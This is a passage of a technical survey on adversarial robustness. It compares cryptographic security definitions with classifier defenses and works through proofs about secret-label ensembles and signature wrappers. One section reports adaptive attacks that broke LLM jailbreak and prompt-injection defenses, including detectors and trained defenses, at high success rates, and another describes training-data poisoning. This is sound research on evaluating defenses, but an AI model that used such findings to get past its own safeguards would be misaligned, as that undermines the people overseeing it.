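| 2026, first setting | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| 2024, second setting | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.000005 |
| 2026, second setting | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

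The improvement is greatest on the attacker's side. An attack that is allowed to change a defender's flag rate by as much as 0.58 is hardly hidden. With a limit of 0.02, a defender who flags half of natural inputs would need to see about 2,500 hostile ones before the change amounted to two standard errors. In the second setting of the 2026 proof, the learned classifier's clean error is below 1%, so the attack makes every small defender wrong at least ten times as often.

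Gluch and colleagues call the result good news either way, because a defender either has a defense or knows that looking for one with the same resources is pointless. But the theorem does not establish which case holds for a given task. The gap also means that the defender needs far more computation than the attacker. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a defender who performs 10^24 operations, about as many as it takes to train a large language model, gets a guarantee against attackers who perform up to 10^12, which a single graphics processor can do in less than a second.

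### Defenders who compute after the attacker moves

In the games so far, the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds. But a defender could do more work after seeing the attacker's input, as a language model does when it reasons for longer about a hard question. Gluch and colleagues call this an active adversarial defense. The defender still publishes a model and a flagging rule, but computes the final answer in a separate phase after the input arrives.

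They construct a task that has an active defense but no ordinary one. The task is generative, meaning an input can have many valid answers. It is built on a long computation with no substantial shortcut, so reaching step ℓ takes about ℓ steps of work. An input contains the state of the computation at some step ℓ, called its level, and a short proof that the state is genuine. A valid answer is any genuine state at least √ℓ steps further on. Natural inputs nearly always have low levels, and half of them are encrypted so that the defender cannot read the level.

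A model trained with about S steps of work can store a few states from far along the computation and answer every natural input with one of them. To defeat it, an attacker submits a low-level input and uses each answer as the next input. Each valid answer raises the level by at least √ℓ, where ℓ is the current level, so the attacker reaches level S after about 2√S rounds, or two million for S = 10^12. Somewhere around that level, the model runs out of stored states and gives an invalid answer. The attacker then encrypts the input that caused the failure and submits the result, which looks natural to the defender. The attacker can create encrypted inputs that only the attacker can decrypt, and so can check that the model also fails on them.

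An active defender can compute an answer when an input arrives instead of storing one for every level. The defender continues the computation from the state in the input for √ℓ more steps, working on the encrypted data if necessary. An attacker of size about S cannot produce an input above about level S, so the defender never needs more than about √S steps, or a million in the example. This defense works even if the attacker knows the full procedure.

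When the gap in computation is just below quadratic, the task therefore has no transferable attack, because the active defender's second phase alone answers every input that an attacker can make. It also has no ordinary adversarial defense, because the attacker can exhaust any published model. The construction depends on several cryptographic assumptions and requires the published model to run in far fewer than √S steps. Without this limit, the defender could publish the second phase as the model.

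Classification tasks cannot behave this way, because a disagreement between two answers always means that at least one is wrong, which is not true of generative tasks. A defender can publish an ordinary classifier and have the flagging rule compare the classifier's labels with those of the active procedure. This turns the active defense into an ordinary one of about the same total size. Nobody knows whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defense at a quadratic gap, or whether some classification task has neither at a smaller gap.

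The evidence from practical systems is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when they had more time to compute, though attackers could sometimes make them reason less or about the wrong thing. They also cite tests by Croce and colleagues (2022) of image defenses that do extra computation on each input. None improved on fixed defenses, and all made the classifier slower. The active defender in the theorem does not use its trained model in the second phase, so the theorem does not explain why a model that reasons for longer might be more robust.

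### The record of tested defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven depended on what they call obfuscated gradients. These defenses hid or distorted the information that shows an attacker how to change each pixel, but the adversarial examples still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, leaving five with an accuracy of 5% or less. The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack on small color pictures.

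Designers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defenses from recent conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all had passed an adaptive test, so passing one shows only that a defense withstood that attacker. Many designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have defeated all thirteen.

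Some reported results were impossible. The defense that Carlini broke three times had a reported accuracy of more than 60% on handwritten digits when each pixel could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With changes that large, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform gray, so no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time. Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses by then.

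Defenses for language models have fared no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of these were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

| Approach | Defenses | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
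| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Against MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the defense and 95% of the time when it knew the full design. In a contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively broke every defense they faced. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%.

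Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure the minimum needed. They accept that a defense may legitimately rely on the amount of computation an attack requires, but they distinguish such a defense from one that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another team that made three changes to the attack Circuit Breakers' designers had used and broke both released versions of the defense 100% of the time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that training on adversarial examples still holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

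*AnchorRep* (2026) proposes a defense against attacks prepared on other language models and tests it with five adaptive attacks on each of five models. Averaged over all 25 combinations, the attack success rate falls from 54% to 36%. But an attacker can choose the attack that works best on each model, and the average for the best attack falls only from 82% to 69%. On one model, the defense cuts one attack's success rate from 76% to 2%, so a test with only that attack would have made the defense look nearly perfect, but another attack still succeeds 66% of the time.

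*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that Progent, a defense that controls an AI agent's actions from outside the language model, resisted an attack designed for it. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. Without a defense, as many as 58% of attacks succeeded in one application. However, the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and since it did worse than the standard attack, it is probably far from the strongest possible.

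## How small the attacker's chance must be

Even strong attacks on classifiers sometimes fail, so a security definition must specify how often an attacker may succeed. A concrete definition requires that no attacker who takes at most t steps succeeds with probability above ε. For example, if a cipher has a 128-bit key and no weakness, an attacker who tries t keys finds the right one with probability t/2^128. For t = 2^60, this is 2^−68, or about one in 300 billion billion.

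A company that ships one network needs a limit on the attacker's advantage against that network. An asymptotic guarantee doesn't provide one, because it only requires the advantage to become negligible as n grows over an infinite sequence of networks.

### Security in bits

Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, compared the success rates that different fields tolerate, with credit to the security researcher David Evans:

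| Field | Attack success rate that designers aim for | Rate at which they call a system broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 |
| Systems security | 2^−32 | 2^−20 |
| Machine learning | 2^−1 | 2^0 |

Cryptographers call a cipher broken if an attack doubles the attacker's chance of success, whereas machine-learning researchers call a defense broken only once an attack always works. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that cryptographers require proofs, and that machine-learning defenses assume an "artificially limited adversary".

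An attacker's success rate of 2^−n corresponds to n bits of security. A rate of 2^−128 is therefore 128 bits, and a rate of 30% is about 1.7 bits, because 2^−1.7 is about 0.3. This conversion makes classifiers look slightly more secure than they are, since a cipher's designers also state how many steps the attacker may take.

The table below converts some of the best published results on standard image sets. CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but 100 classes. Color values run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each color value, and the ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures.

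| Images | Budget | Evidence | Clean error | Attacker's success rate | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Attacks | 6.3% | At least 26.3% | At most 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Attacks | 4.5% | At least 12.7% | At most 2.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Attacks | 24.8% | At least 57.3% | At most 0.80 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Attacks | 21.2% | At least 37.9% | At most 1.40 |
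| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | Certificate | 7.3% | At most 18.3% | At least 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | Certificate | 7.3% | At most 44.2% | At least 1.18 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | Certificate | 43.0% | At most 58.8% | At least 0.77 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Certificate | 59.0% | At most 77.6% | At least 0.37 |

The ℓ∞ figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests published defenses with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and records when another attack does better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the source of the other two attack figures and notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Those two figures rest on AutoAttack alone and may be too favorable to the defenses. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network defended by the same method fell from 75.3% to 73.1% under a further attack.

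The certified figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose networks limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, so certified accuracy counts only pictures that the network also labels correctly. The certified budgets are small compared with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels lets the attacker move a straight-line distance of up to about 6, six times the largest distance in the certified rows.

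Progress has been slow by this measure. A 2018 network by Madry and colleagues has 44.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, or 0.84 bits. The best network from 2024 has 1.93 bits, a gain of about one bit in six years.

These averages also understate the danger from an attacker who can choose among pictures. Against the best CIFAR-10 network, someone who attacks ten random pictures has a 95% chance of fooling it at least once. In an experiment Evans describes, an attacker with 1,000 pictures wanted to fool a robustly trained network on any ten of them. The attacker needed about 24,000 queries when taking the pictures in random order, but about 20 when first trying alterations that had worked on other networks and starting with the pictures on which those networks had been easiest to fool. A concrete security claim should therefore state whether t is the effort needed to fool the classifier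 on a given picture or on the easiest of many.

### The floor set by clean error

The attacker may return the picture unchanged, so no defense can push the success rate below the clean error. Bunzel lists the best accuracy of any network on each image set, with or without a defense. The corresponding errors are 0.5% on CIFAR-10 (7.6 bits), 3.9% on CIFAR-100 (4.7 bits) and 9% on ImageNet (3.5 bits). Even a defense that stopped every attack without reducing accuracy could not exceed these bit values. In practice defenses reduce accuracy, and none of the 186 robust networks that Bunzel examined was as accurate as the best ordinary one.

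The definition of Garg and colleagues can allow for this by limiting only the excess over the clean error, but for today's classifiers that excess is also far from negligible. For the best CIFAR-10 network it is 26.3% − 6.3% = 20%, still only 2.3 bits.

Testing could not confirm a cryptographic level of security. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures. If an attacker failed on all of them, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 0.03%, which corresponds to 11.7 bits of security. Confirming 128 bits, a success rate of 2^−128, in the same way would take about 10^39 pictures. Cryptographers derive such a rate from the assumption that some problem is hard, rather than measuring it.

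### What could serve as the security parameter

A cipher's designer can add one bit to the key, which doubles the work of trying every key and hardly slows honest users. Nobody has found a setting with a similar effect in an image classifier.

**Input dimension** is the parameter n in the game of Garg and colleagues. It works as the parameter when each added part of the input gives independent evidence about the label. In the earlier example of noisy copies, this made the chance of beating a majority vote shrink exponentially. But doubling a photograph's resolution mostly adds pixels that resemble their neighbors and gives the attacker more values to change. A typical ImageNet classifier takes 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 classifier. Attackers succeed more often against the best ImageNet network than against the best CIFAR-10 network, even with half the ℓ∞ budget, although ImageNet's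 1,000 classes also make classification harder.

**More classes** help the attacker. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, but at the same budget the attacker's success rate is 26% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100. More classes would make it harder to hit one particular wrong label by luck, but in the usual game the attacker wins with any wrong label.

**Increasing model size** lowers the attacker's success rate, but very slowly. RobustBench lists three networks that one team trained on the same 100 million synthetic images. The attacker succeeds 41.5% of the time against the smallest, which has about 11 million weights, and 33.9% of the time against the largest, which has about 270 million, a gain of 0.3 bits. When Hu and colleagues tested certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 distance of 1, using 16 times as many weights reduced the share of pictures without a valid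 certificate from 77.1% to 70.0%, or about 0.035 bits per doubling. At that rate, 128 bits would require more than 3,600 doublings. If each doubling removes a fixed fraction of the failures, the failure rate falls only as an inverse power of the model's size, which is not negligible.

**Key length** can serve as a security parameter only if a reduction shows that any attacker who can fool the classifier can also break the keyed scheme. This condition holds for the signature construction but not for classifiers that shuffle pixels with a secret key, because an attacker can fool those without guessing the key.

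### Why repetition does not help

Cryptographers can turn weak security into strong security by repetition. Suppose efficient attackers can invert some function on at most three quarters of random inputs. If a designer requires the attacker to invert it on k independent inputs at once, the chance of success falls roughly as (3/4)^k. About 310 inputs bring it down to 2^−128.

The natural equivalent for classifiers is to train many networks and take a majority vote. If an attack fools each network with probability p < 1/2, independently of the others, a standard bound shows that it fools at least half of k networks with probability at most

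(4p(1 − p))^(k/2).

If networks failed independently, a majority vote of about 700 would be enough for 128 bits at p = 0.263, the rate for the best CIFAR-10 network. The vote would also reduce the clean error to 2^−128, which is unrealistic because some pictures, such as a blurred one that could be a cat or a dog, are hard for all 700 networks.

Attacks produce correlated errors too. Evans reports that pictures prepared on an attacker's own networks made an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier output the wrong label the attacker chose 63% of the time. An attacker can also search for one picture that fools several networks at once, and such a picture is more likely to fool others. If a tenth of pictures can be altered to fool every network in the ensemble, the attacker's success rate stays at 10% or more no matter how many networks vote, which limits the defense to 3.3 bits. Shi and colleagues try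 to avoid such shared failures in their ensemble by assigning labels at random.

Fresh inputs are also hard to get. In the cryptographic version, the challenger draws k fresh problems. A self-driving car can photograph a stop sign 100 times, but a sticker on the sign will be in every photograph.

### How an attacker can amplify a small error

For some kinds of input, it is the attacker who can amplify. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody consider inputs with n independent parts, which mathematicians call a product distribution. The classifier gets a share μ of them wrong, and the attacker wants to raise this to ρ. The attacker may replace any part with any other possible value, and the distance is the number of parts changed. They prove that a polynomial-time attacker can do this with an average of at most

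b = (2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes. For fixed μ and ρ, this is on the order of √n, a vanishing share of the input as n grows.

Concentration of measure had already shown that a misclassified input exists near almost every input. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a computational version, in which an efficient algorithm finds one. Their attacker goes through the input from beginning to end and keeps track of one number, the chance that the classifier would be wrong if all the remaining parts were drawn afresh. This chance starts at μ. At each part, the attacker does the following:

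1. Sample some possible values for this part. For each, complete the rest of the input at random many times and count how often the classifier is wrong.
2. If the best value raises the chance of an error by at least a threshold τ, use it.
3. If the part's actual value lowers the chance by at least τ, replace it with the best value found.
4. Otherwise, leave the part alone.

Once the last part has been drawn, the chance is either 0 or 1, and the attacker wins if it is 1.

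The attacker makes at most about 1/τ changes on average, because each one raises the chance of success by about τ or more compared with leaving that part alone, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The attack usually succeeds because the parts left alone move the chance by less than τ each and do not lower it on average. Over n parts, these movements typically add up to no more than about τ√n, and the attacker fails only if the chance falls from its starting value μ to 0. Setting τ to a small enough multiple of μ/√n makes that unlikely, and the average number of changes is then at most on the order of √n/μ.

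Suppose the inputs are strings of a million random bits, the classifier gets 10% of them wrong, and the attacker wants it to be wrong 99% of the time. Then

b = (2/0.1) · √(1,000,000 · ln 200) ≈ 46,000,

or 4.6% of the bits. An attacker who simply substituted a random string that the classifier gets wrong would change about half of them. With 100 million bits, the share falls to 0.46%, so a longer input helps the attacker here.

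The theorem is much weaker for accurate classifiers on short inputs. For 10,000-bit inputs and an error of 1%, the formula again gives 46,000 changes, more than there are bits, even though nearly every string is within about 300 changes of a misclassified one.

Polynomial time can also be very long. For inputs made of bits, the proof bounds the attack's running time by a constant times n^12/(μ(1 − ρ))^5. In the example with a million bits, this is about 10^87 steps, while 2^128 is about 3 × 10^38. The attack may need far fewer steps than this bound, but the theorem as proved does not contradict a concrete claim of security against attackers limited to 2^128 steps.

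### Which definitions the attack rules out

The theorem does rule out an asymptotic definition. If the parts of the input are independent, the clean error stays above some constant, and the attacker may change a large enough multiple of √n parts, then no classifier is computationally robust under the error-region condition with a permitted risk of, say, 90%. Keeping the weights secret does not help, because the attacker needs only the classifier's labels, the true labels, and a supply of fresh inputs.

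The same method applies to the changed-output condition, except that the attacker steers toward a chosen label instead of a mistake. If a classifier gives each of two labels to half of all million-bit strings, the attacker can force either label 99% of the time by changing about 9,200 bits on average. This works even against a perfect classifier, because the changes then alter the true label too.

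The signature construction is consistent with the theorem because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so the parts are not independent. The majority vote over noisy copies is also consistent with it, because the copies all depend on the same label and the clean error vanishes as n grows.

Photographs do not meet the theorem's conditions either, because neighboring pixels are usually similar rather than independent. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extend the attack to dependent parts, but only if each later part is drawn after the attacker has changed the earlier ones. This condition fits people who send messages in turn, but all the pixels of a photograph exist before the attack begins. The theorem also limits the number of values changed but lets each change by any amount, so it does not cover the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets in the table of current results.

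Applied to photographs anyway, the formula gives about 8,400 changes among an image's 150,528 values, or 5.6%, for the most robust ImageNet network, which has a clean error of 21%. For a network with an error of 1%, it gives about 179,000 changes, which is more than the number of values in the image.

Independence is a more realistic assumption for training data, since a developer may well draw each example independently even though the pixels within it are related. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove a similar result for this case. Suppose that a deterministic training algorithm uses a million random examples and has a 10% chance of producing a network that mislabels a particular picture. An attacker can raise that chance to 99% by replacing an average of about 46,000 examples with other, correctly labeled ones. The attack runs in polynomial time, but the attacker has to retrain the network for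 every random completion of the training set, which would take too much computation to be practical for a large model.

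## Two reductions worked through

Shi et al. and Garg et al. each built a classifier and proved that anyone who can fool it can also do something that seems much harder: fool a randomly trained network without any access to it (Shi et al.) or forge a digital signature (Garg et al.). Shi et al.'s classifier is closer to practice because it takes ordinary photographs as input.

### An ensemble with secret labels

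Shi and colleagues train each network in a vote on a different secret task to keep one altered picture from fooling them all. For each of the M networks, the defender flips a coin for each of the N classes and relabels all training pictures of that class +1 or −1. On CIFAR-10, one network might learn to separate cats, ships and frogs from the other seven classes, and the next might learn to separate airplanes, cats, deer, dogs and trucks from the other five. The training pictures and algorithm are public, and only the coin flips are secret.

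The coin flips for one class across all the networks form a string of M signs called that class's codeword. To classify a picture, the defender runs all M networks and compares their outputs with each codeword. If the nearest codeword differs from the outputs in fewer than rM positions, where r is a threshold the defender sets, the ensemble returns that codeword's class. Otherwise it abstains. Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri introduced such classifiers in 1991 under the name error-correcting output codes, but they wanted accuracy and had no reason to hide the codewords.

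With M = 1,000 and r = 0.05, the ensemble labels a picture "cat" if fewer than 50 networks put it on the wrong side. Because codewords are random, those for "cat" and "dog" differ in about 500 positions. An attacker who wants the label "dog" has to move the outputs from within 50 positions of the "cat" codeword to within 50 of the "dog" codeword. That means changing the outputs of at least about 400 networks without knowing which task any of them learned. If the attacker changes only 200, the ensemble abstains and the attack fails.

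### The assumption and the theorem

In the security challenge, the attacker receives a picture x that the ensemble correctly labels y, and knows everything except the coin flips. The attacker chooses all Q queries before seeing any answers, then receives the labels. The attacker then outputs a perturbation ρ within the budget, and wins if the ensemble gives x + ρ a label other than y without abstaining.

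A simpler challenge involves a single network and no queries. The attacker first picks a target class t and an alteration ρ. The defender then flips the coins, conditioned on y getting +1 and t getting −1, and trains the network. The attack's failure rate δ is the probability that ρ leaves the network's output unchanged. If the network classified x correctly, a changed output means that ρ has moved the picture to the target's side.

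Shi and colleagues assume that δ is not very small for any permitted alteration. Formally, for every constant c > 0, δ is at least 1/N^c once N is large enough. The attacker knows the sides of only two classes, and Shi and colleagues argue that the random placement of the other N − 2 makes the network's behavior hard to predict.

This assumption covers every alteration, however long the attacker spent computing it, so it is a claim about how networks learn, unlike hardness assumptions in cryptography, which are about how long a problem takes to solve. The theorem also limits only the number and timing of the attacker's queries, not the attacker's running time. It is therefore a result about what an attacker can learn from the answers, although Shi and colleagues present their goal as a computational one.

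The theorem starts with an attacker who beats the ensemble with probability ε. Apart from a small chance of error, which depends on Q, the attacker's alteration then has a failure rate against a single random network of

δ < 2(r + √(ln(1/ε) / 2M)).

Turned around, if every alteration has a failure rate of at least δ, and δ is greater than 2r, then

ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

The defender also needs r to be larger than the individual networks' error. If each of 1,000 networks had an independent 3% chance of being wrong about a picture, an ensemble with r = 0.05 would almost never abstain on it. If that chance were 5%, the ensemble would abstain about half the time. So the scheme works only if the networks' clean error is well below half the attack's failure rate.

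Shi's doctoral thesis, *Cryptographic approaches to security and optimization in machine learning* (2020), repeats the theorem and describes it as a proof that the error under attack approaches twice the standard error as the number of classes grows. But in the theorem it is δ that approaches 2r, and δ is the attacker's failure rate against one network, not an error rate of the ensemble.

### How the proof works

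The reduction turns an attack on the ensemble into an attack on one network, f₁, that the attacker cannot query:

1. Flip fresh coins and train M − 1 more networks. Anyone can do this, since the data and the algorithm are public.
2. Run the attack on the ensemble of these M − 1 networks, answer its queries, and obtain an alteration ρ.
3. Show that including f₁ would almost certainly have left every answer unchanged. The same argument applies to each network in turn, so the answers, and therefore ρ, do not depend on the coin flips of any one network.
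4. Fix a target class t and consider one network. With probability 1/2, its coin flips put t on the same side as y, and the proof grants the attacker a match with the target's codeword. Otherwise the attacker needs the output to change, which fails with probability at least δ. Each network therefore differs from the target's codeword with probability at least δ/2.
5. Across M networks, the expected number of differences is at least δM/2, but the attacker needs fewer than rM. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

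The last step requires the networks to succeed or fail independently, which is not true of an ordinary ensemble. Here the defender flips the coins separately for each network, so the outcomes are independent if ρ does not depend on the flips. An alteration that fools most networks has a low δ.

The formula omits a factor of N − 1. The attacker may aim for any of the N − 1 wrong classes, and Shi and colleagues add up the chances for all of them in the proof but leave the factor out of the result. With ten classes, the bound should be nine times as large.

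### Putting numbers in

The table gives the bound as stated, without the missing factor, for r = 0.05. The two smaller ensembles are the sizes Shi tested on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

| Failure rate δ | 32 networks | 128 networks | 1,000 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No bound | No bound | No bound |
| 0.2 | 85% | 53% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 8% | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.004% | 2 × 10^−35 |

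For 1,000 networks and δ = 0.3, the exponent is −2,000 × (0.15 − 0.05)² = −20, and e^−20 is about 2 × 10^−9. The missing factor raises this to 2 × 10^−8. About 4,550 networks would bring it down to 2^−128, so the number of networks would work much like key length. But at δ = 0.1, δ/2 equals r, so adding networks does not help.

Shi and colleagues use the number of classes, N, as the security parameter. They let M grow polynomially in N while r shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and they expect security to improve on tasks with more classes. However, a defender cannot add classes to a task to make it safer, and a smaller r requires a more accurate network. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 1/N is 0.1%. The best ImageNet classifier mislabels about 9% of pictures, and even if half of those errors stayed within the same random group, the remaining 4.5% would still be far above 0.1%.

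An experiment on ten classes also cannot refute the assumption when it is stated asymptotically, because the assumption then applies only above some unspecified N. A defender who wants to use the bound has to claim a particular δ for a particular task, which other people can test.

### The frog problem

Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 by training 40 networks on random relabelings. They altered each test picture toward each of the nine wrong classes, changing each color value by at most 8/255, and counted how often a network that separated the picture's true class from the target class changed its output. They computed the alterations using an ordinary ten-class network, as an attacker without queries might.

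For most pairs of classes, the attack failed often enough on most pictures to satisfy the assumption. Many pictures violated it when the target was "frog", and the worst pair was deer altered to look like frogs. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs are so distinctive that a network builds "a kind of frog detector" even when frogs share a label with several other classes. The attacker can then trigger the detector without knowing which other classes share the label. Because the attacker may choose the target, one such class can leave a picture without a useful bound.

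Even the favorable results give only an upper limit on δ, because the assumption covers every alteration and Shi and colleagues tried only two ways of computing one. An attacker who knows the design would train many random binary networks and look for an alteration that works on most of them. Shi and colleagues argue that there are too many possible labelings to try them all, but ten classes can be divided into two nonempty groups in only 511 ways, and only 256 of these separate a given pair, so an attacker could train a network for every one. Each picture's failure rate is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only about 20 of the 40 networks.

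The tests of the whole ensemble used 32 networks on CIFAR-10 and 128 on handwritten digits. The attacker labeled pictures by querying the ensemble, trained a small two-layer substitute on them over several rounds, and altered test pictures in a single step. Shi and colleagues report good accuracy under this attack at low values of r, counting abstentions as successes. The theorem can hardly explain this result, because with the missing factor, the bound at δ = 0.3 is 70% for the larger ensemble, and there is no bound for the smaller one. The theorem also covers only one round of queries.

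The defender also cannot easily raise δ by training each network to resist adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues note that robust training makes the individual networks less accurate on ordinary pictures, which requires a larger r and so weakens the bound.

### A gap in the proof

The third step of the reduction depends on a lemma that a single network almost never determines the ensemble's answer to a query. It can do so only if the other networks' outputs are exactly at the threshold distance from some codeword. Shi and colleagues bound the probability of this by dividing the number of strings at that distance by the total number of strings, 2^(M−1). For 1,000 networks, ten classes and r = 0.05, the bound is below 10^−214.

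This calculation is correct only if every string of outputs is equally likely, whatever the codewords are. But a network's output on a picture of a cat usually equals its coin flip for cats, because the defender trained it to reproduce that flip. The lemma's premise is false for any ensemble that works, because if the outputs were independent of the codewords, they would practically never come within 50 positions of one, and the ensemble would abstain on every picture.

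The conclusion still holds for clear pictures. If each network has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 10 of the 1,000 will be wrong, and the chance that exactly 49 of the other 999 are wrong is less than 10^−18. If a picture is blurred and each network has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 will be wrong, and the chance that exactly 49 of the other 999 are wrong is about 6%. When that happens, the remaining network determines whether the ensemble answers "cat" or abstains.

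An attacker can prepare such pictures without adaptive queries. The attacker trains a private ensemble with new coin flips, blends a picture of a cat with plain gray, and keeps the blends on which about 5% of the private networks are wrong. The defender's networks come from the same training process, so about 5% of them should be wrong on these blends too. Whether the defender's ensemble abstains on each blend then depends on the defender's coin flips. The attacker computes the alteration from these answers, so it may also depend on those coin flips, and the independence needed in the last step of the proof is no longer assured.

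This means the proof fails for queries near a threshold, but it is not an attack, because each answer reveals little and the attacker still has to reach another codeword. Shi's thesis contains the same lemma with the same count.

A cruder argument saves part of the theorem. Each query has at most N + 1 answers, counting abstention, so Q queries have at most (N + 1)^Q sequences of answers. Each sequence leads the attacker to one alteration, which is fixed independently of the coin flips. The bound for a fixed alteration applies to each of them, and adding these up gives

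ε ≤ (N + 1)^Q · (N − 1) · exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With ten classes, 1,000 networks, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the attacker's chance is at most 0.3% after five queries and 36% after seven, but this version gives no bound after eight. It does cover adaptive queries, since an attacker who waits for each answer still sees one of at most 11^Q sequences. Each additional query requires about 120 more networks, so protecting against the roughly 10,000 queries that the boundary attack needs would take 1.2 million networks. The count is pessimistic because the answer to a clear picture is predictable and reveals almost nothing, but a better bound would need a proof of how much the answers near a threshold reveal.

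### Later tests of similar ensembles

In 2019, Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami proposed a related ensemble in which groups of networks share most of their layers. They reported 57.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to less than 5%. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) returned to fully separate networks with random codewords, as in the design of Shi and colleagues. Its ensembles never abstain, and the attackers had white-box access.

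| Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, budget 0.031 | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack, budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85.8% | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| 32 | 86.6% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| 64 | 87.5% | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The accuracy of ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 networks fell to almost zero, so training on different tasks does help. Keeping the networks separate also helps, since the 16-network ensemble's accuracy under one attack dropped from 26.4% to 1.4% when groups of four shared layers. But larger ensembles did slightly worse, whereas in the theorem of Shi and colleagues each added network makes the attack harder. Philippon and Gagné attribute the worse performance to the difficulty of keeping the tasks different in a longer code.

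The two results are compatible, because an attacker who sees the networks can fit the alteration to them. But CIFAR-10 allows so few possible tasks that an attacker could train private copies and fit the alteration to those, without seeing the real networks. Abstention might stop many such attacks. To fool the 16-network ensemble, the attacker needed to change only four outputs, and the outputs for the altered pictures usually ended up far from any other class's codeword. An ensemble with a strict threshold would probably have rejected many of these pictures, although an attacker who knew about the threshold would have aimed closer to another codeword.

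*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested defenses against attackers who cannot see the weights. Its main attack trains a substitute model on training pictures labeled by the defense. An attacker can choose all these pictures in advance, so the queries are non-adaptive in the sense of the theorem. Of nine defenses tested, including the ensemble of Verma and Swami, seven improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The repaired bound would cover an attack that queries all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures only if the ensemble had about six million networks. Neither Mahmood and colleagues nor Philippon and Gagné tested the ensemble of Shi and colleagues.

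### The signature wrapper

Garg and colleagues' classifier abstains on any input without a valid signature, so it needs the public verification key. If the key were fixed, it would be extra information that a learner could not get from examples alone, and nobody without the signing key could generate new examples. Each input therefore has its own key pair. Whoever generates the input signs x, attaches the signature σ and the verification key vk, and discards the signing key.

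This would let an attacker replace vk with their own key and sign anything. Garg and colleagues therefore store vk in an error-correcting code, a longer string from which a decoder can recover the key even if someone has changed a fixed share of the bits. They set the perturbation budget to the number of errors the code can correct, so the attacker cannot change the decoded key.

Suppose some efficient attacker fools the wrapped classifier. A forger can use this attacker as follows:

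1. The forger receives a verification key vk in the forgery game.
2. The forger draws a labeled example (x, y), asks the challenger to sign x, and receives σ.
3. The forger encodes vk, gives the attacker x, σ, the encoded key and the label y, and answers the attacker's queries by running the classifier.
4. The attacker returns an altered input, containing x′ and σ′, and the forger submits these as a forgery.

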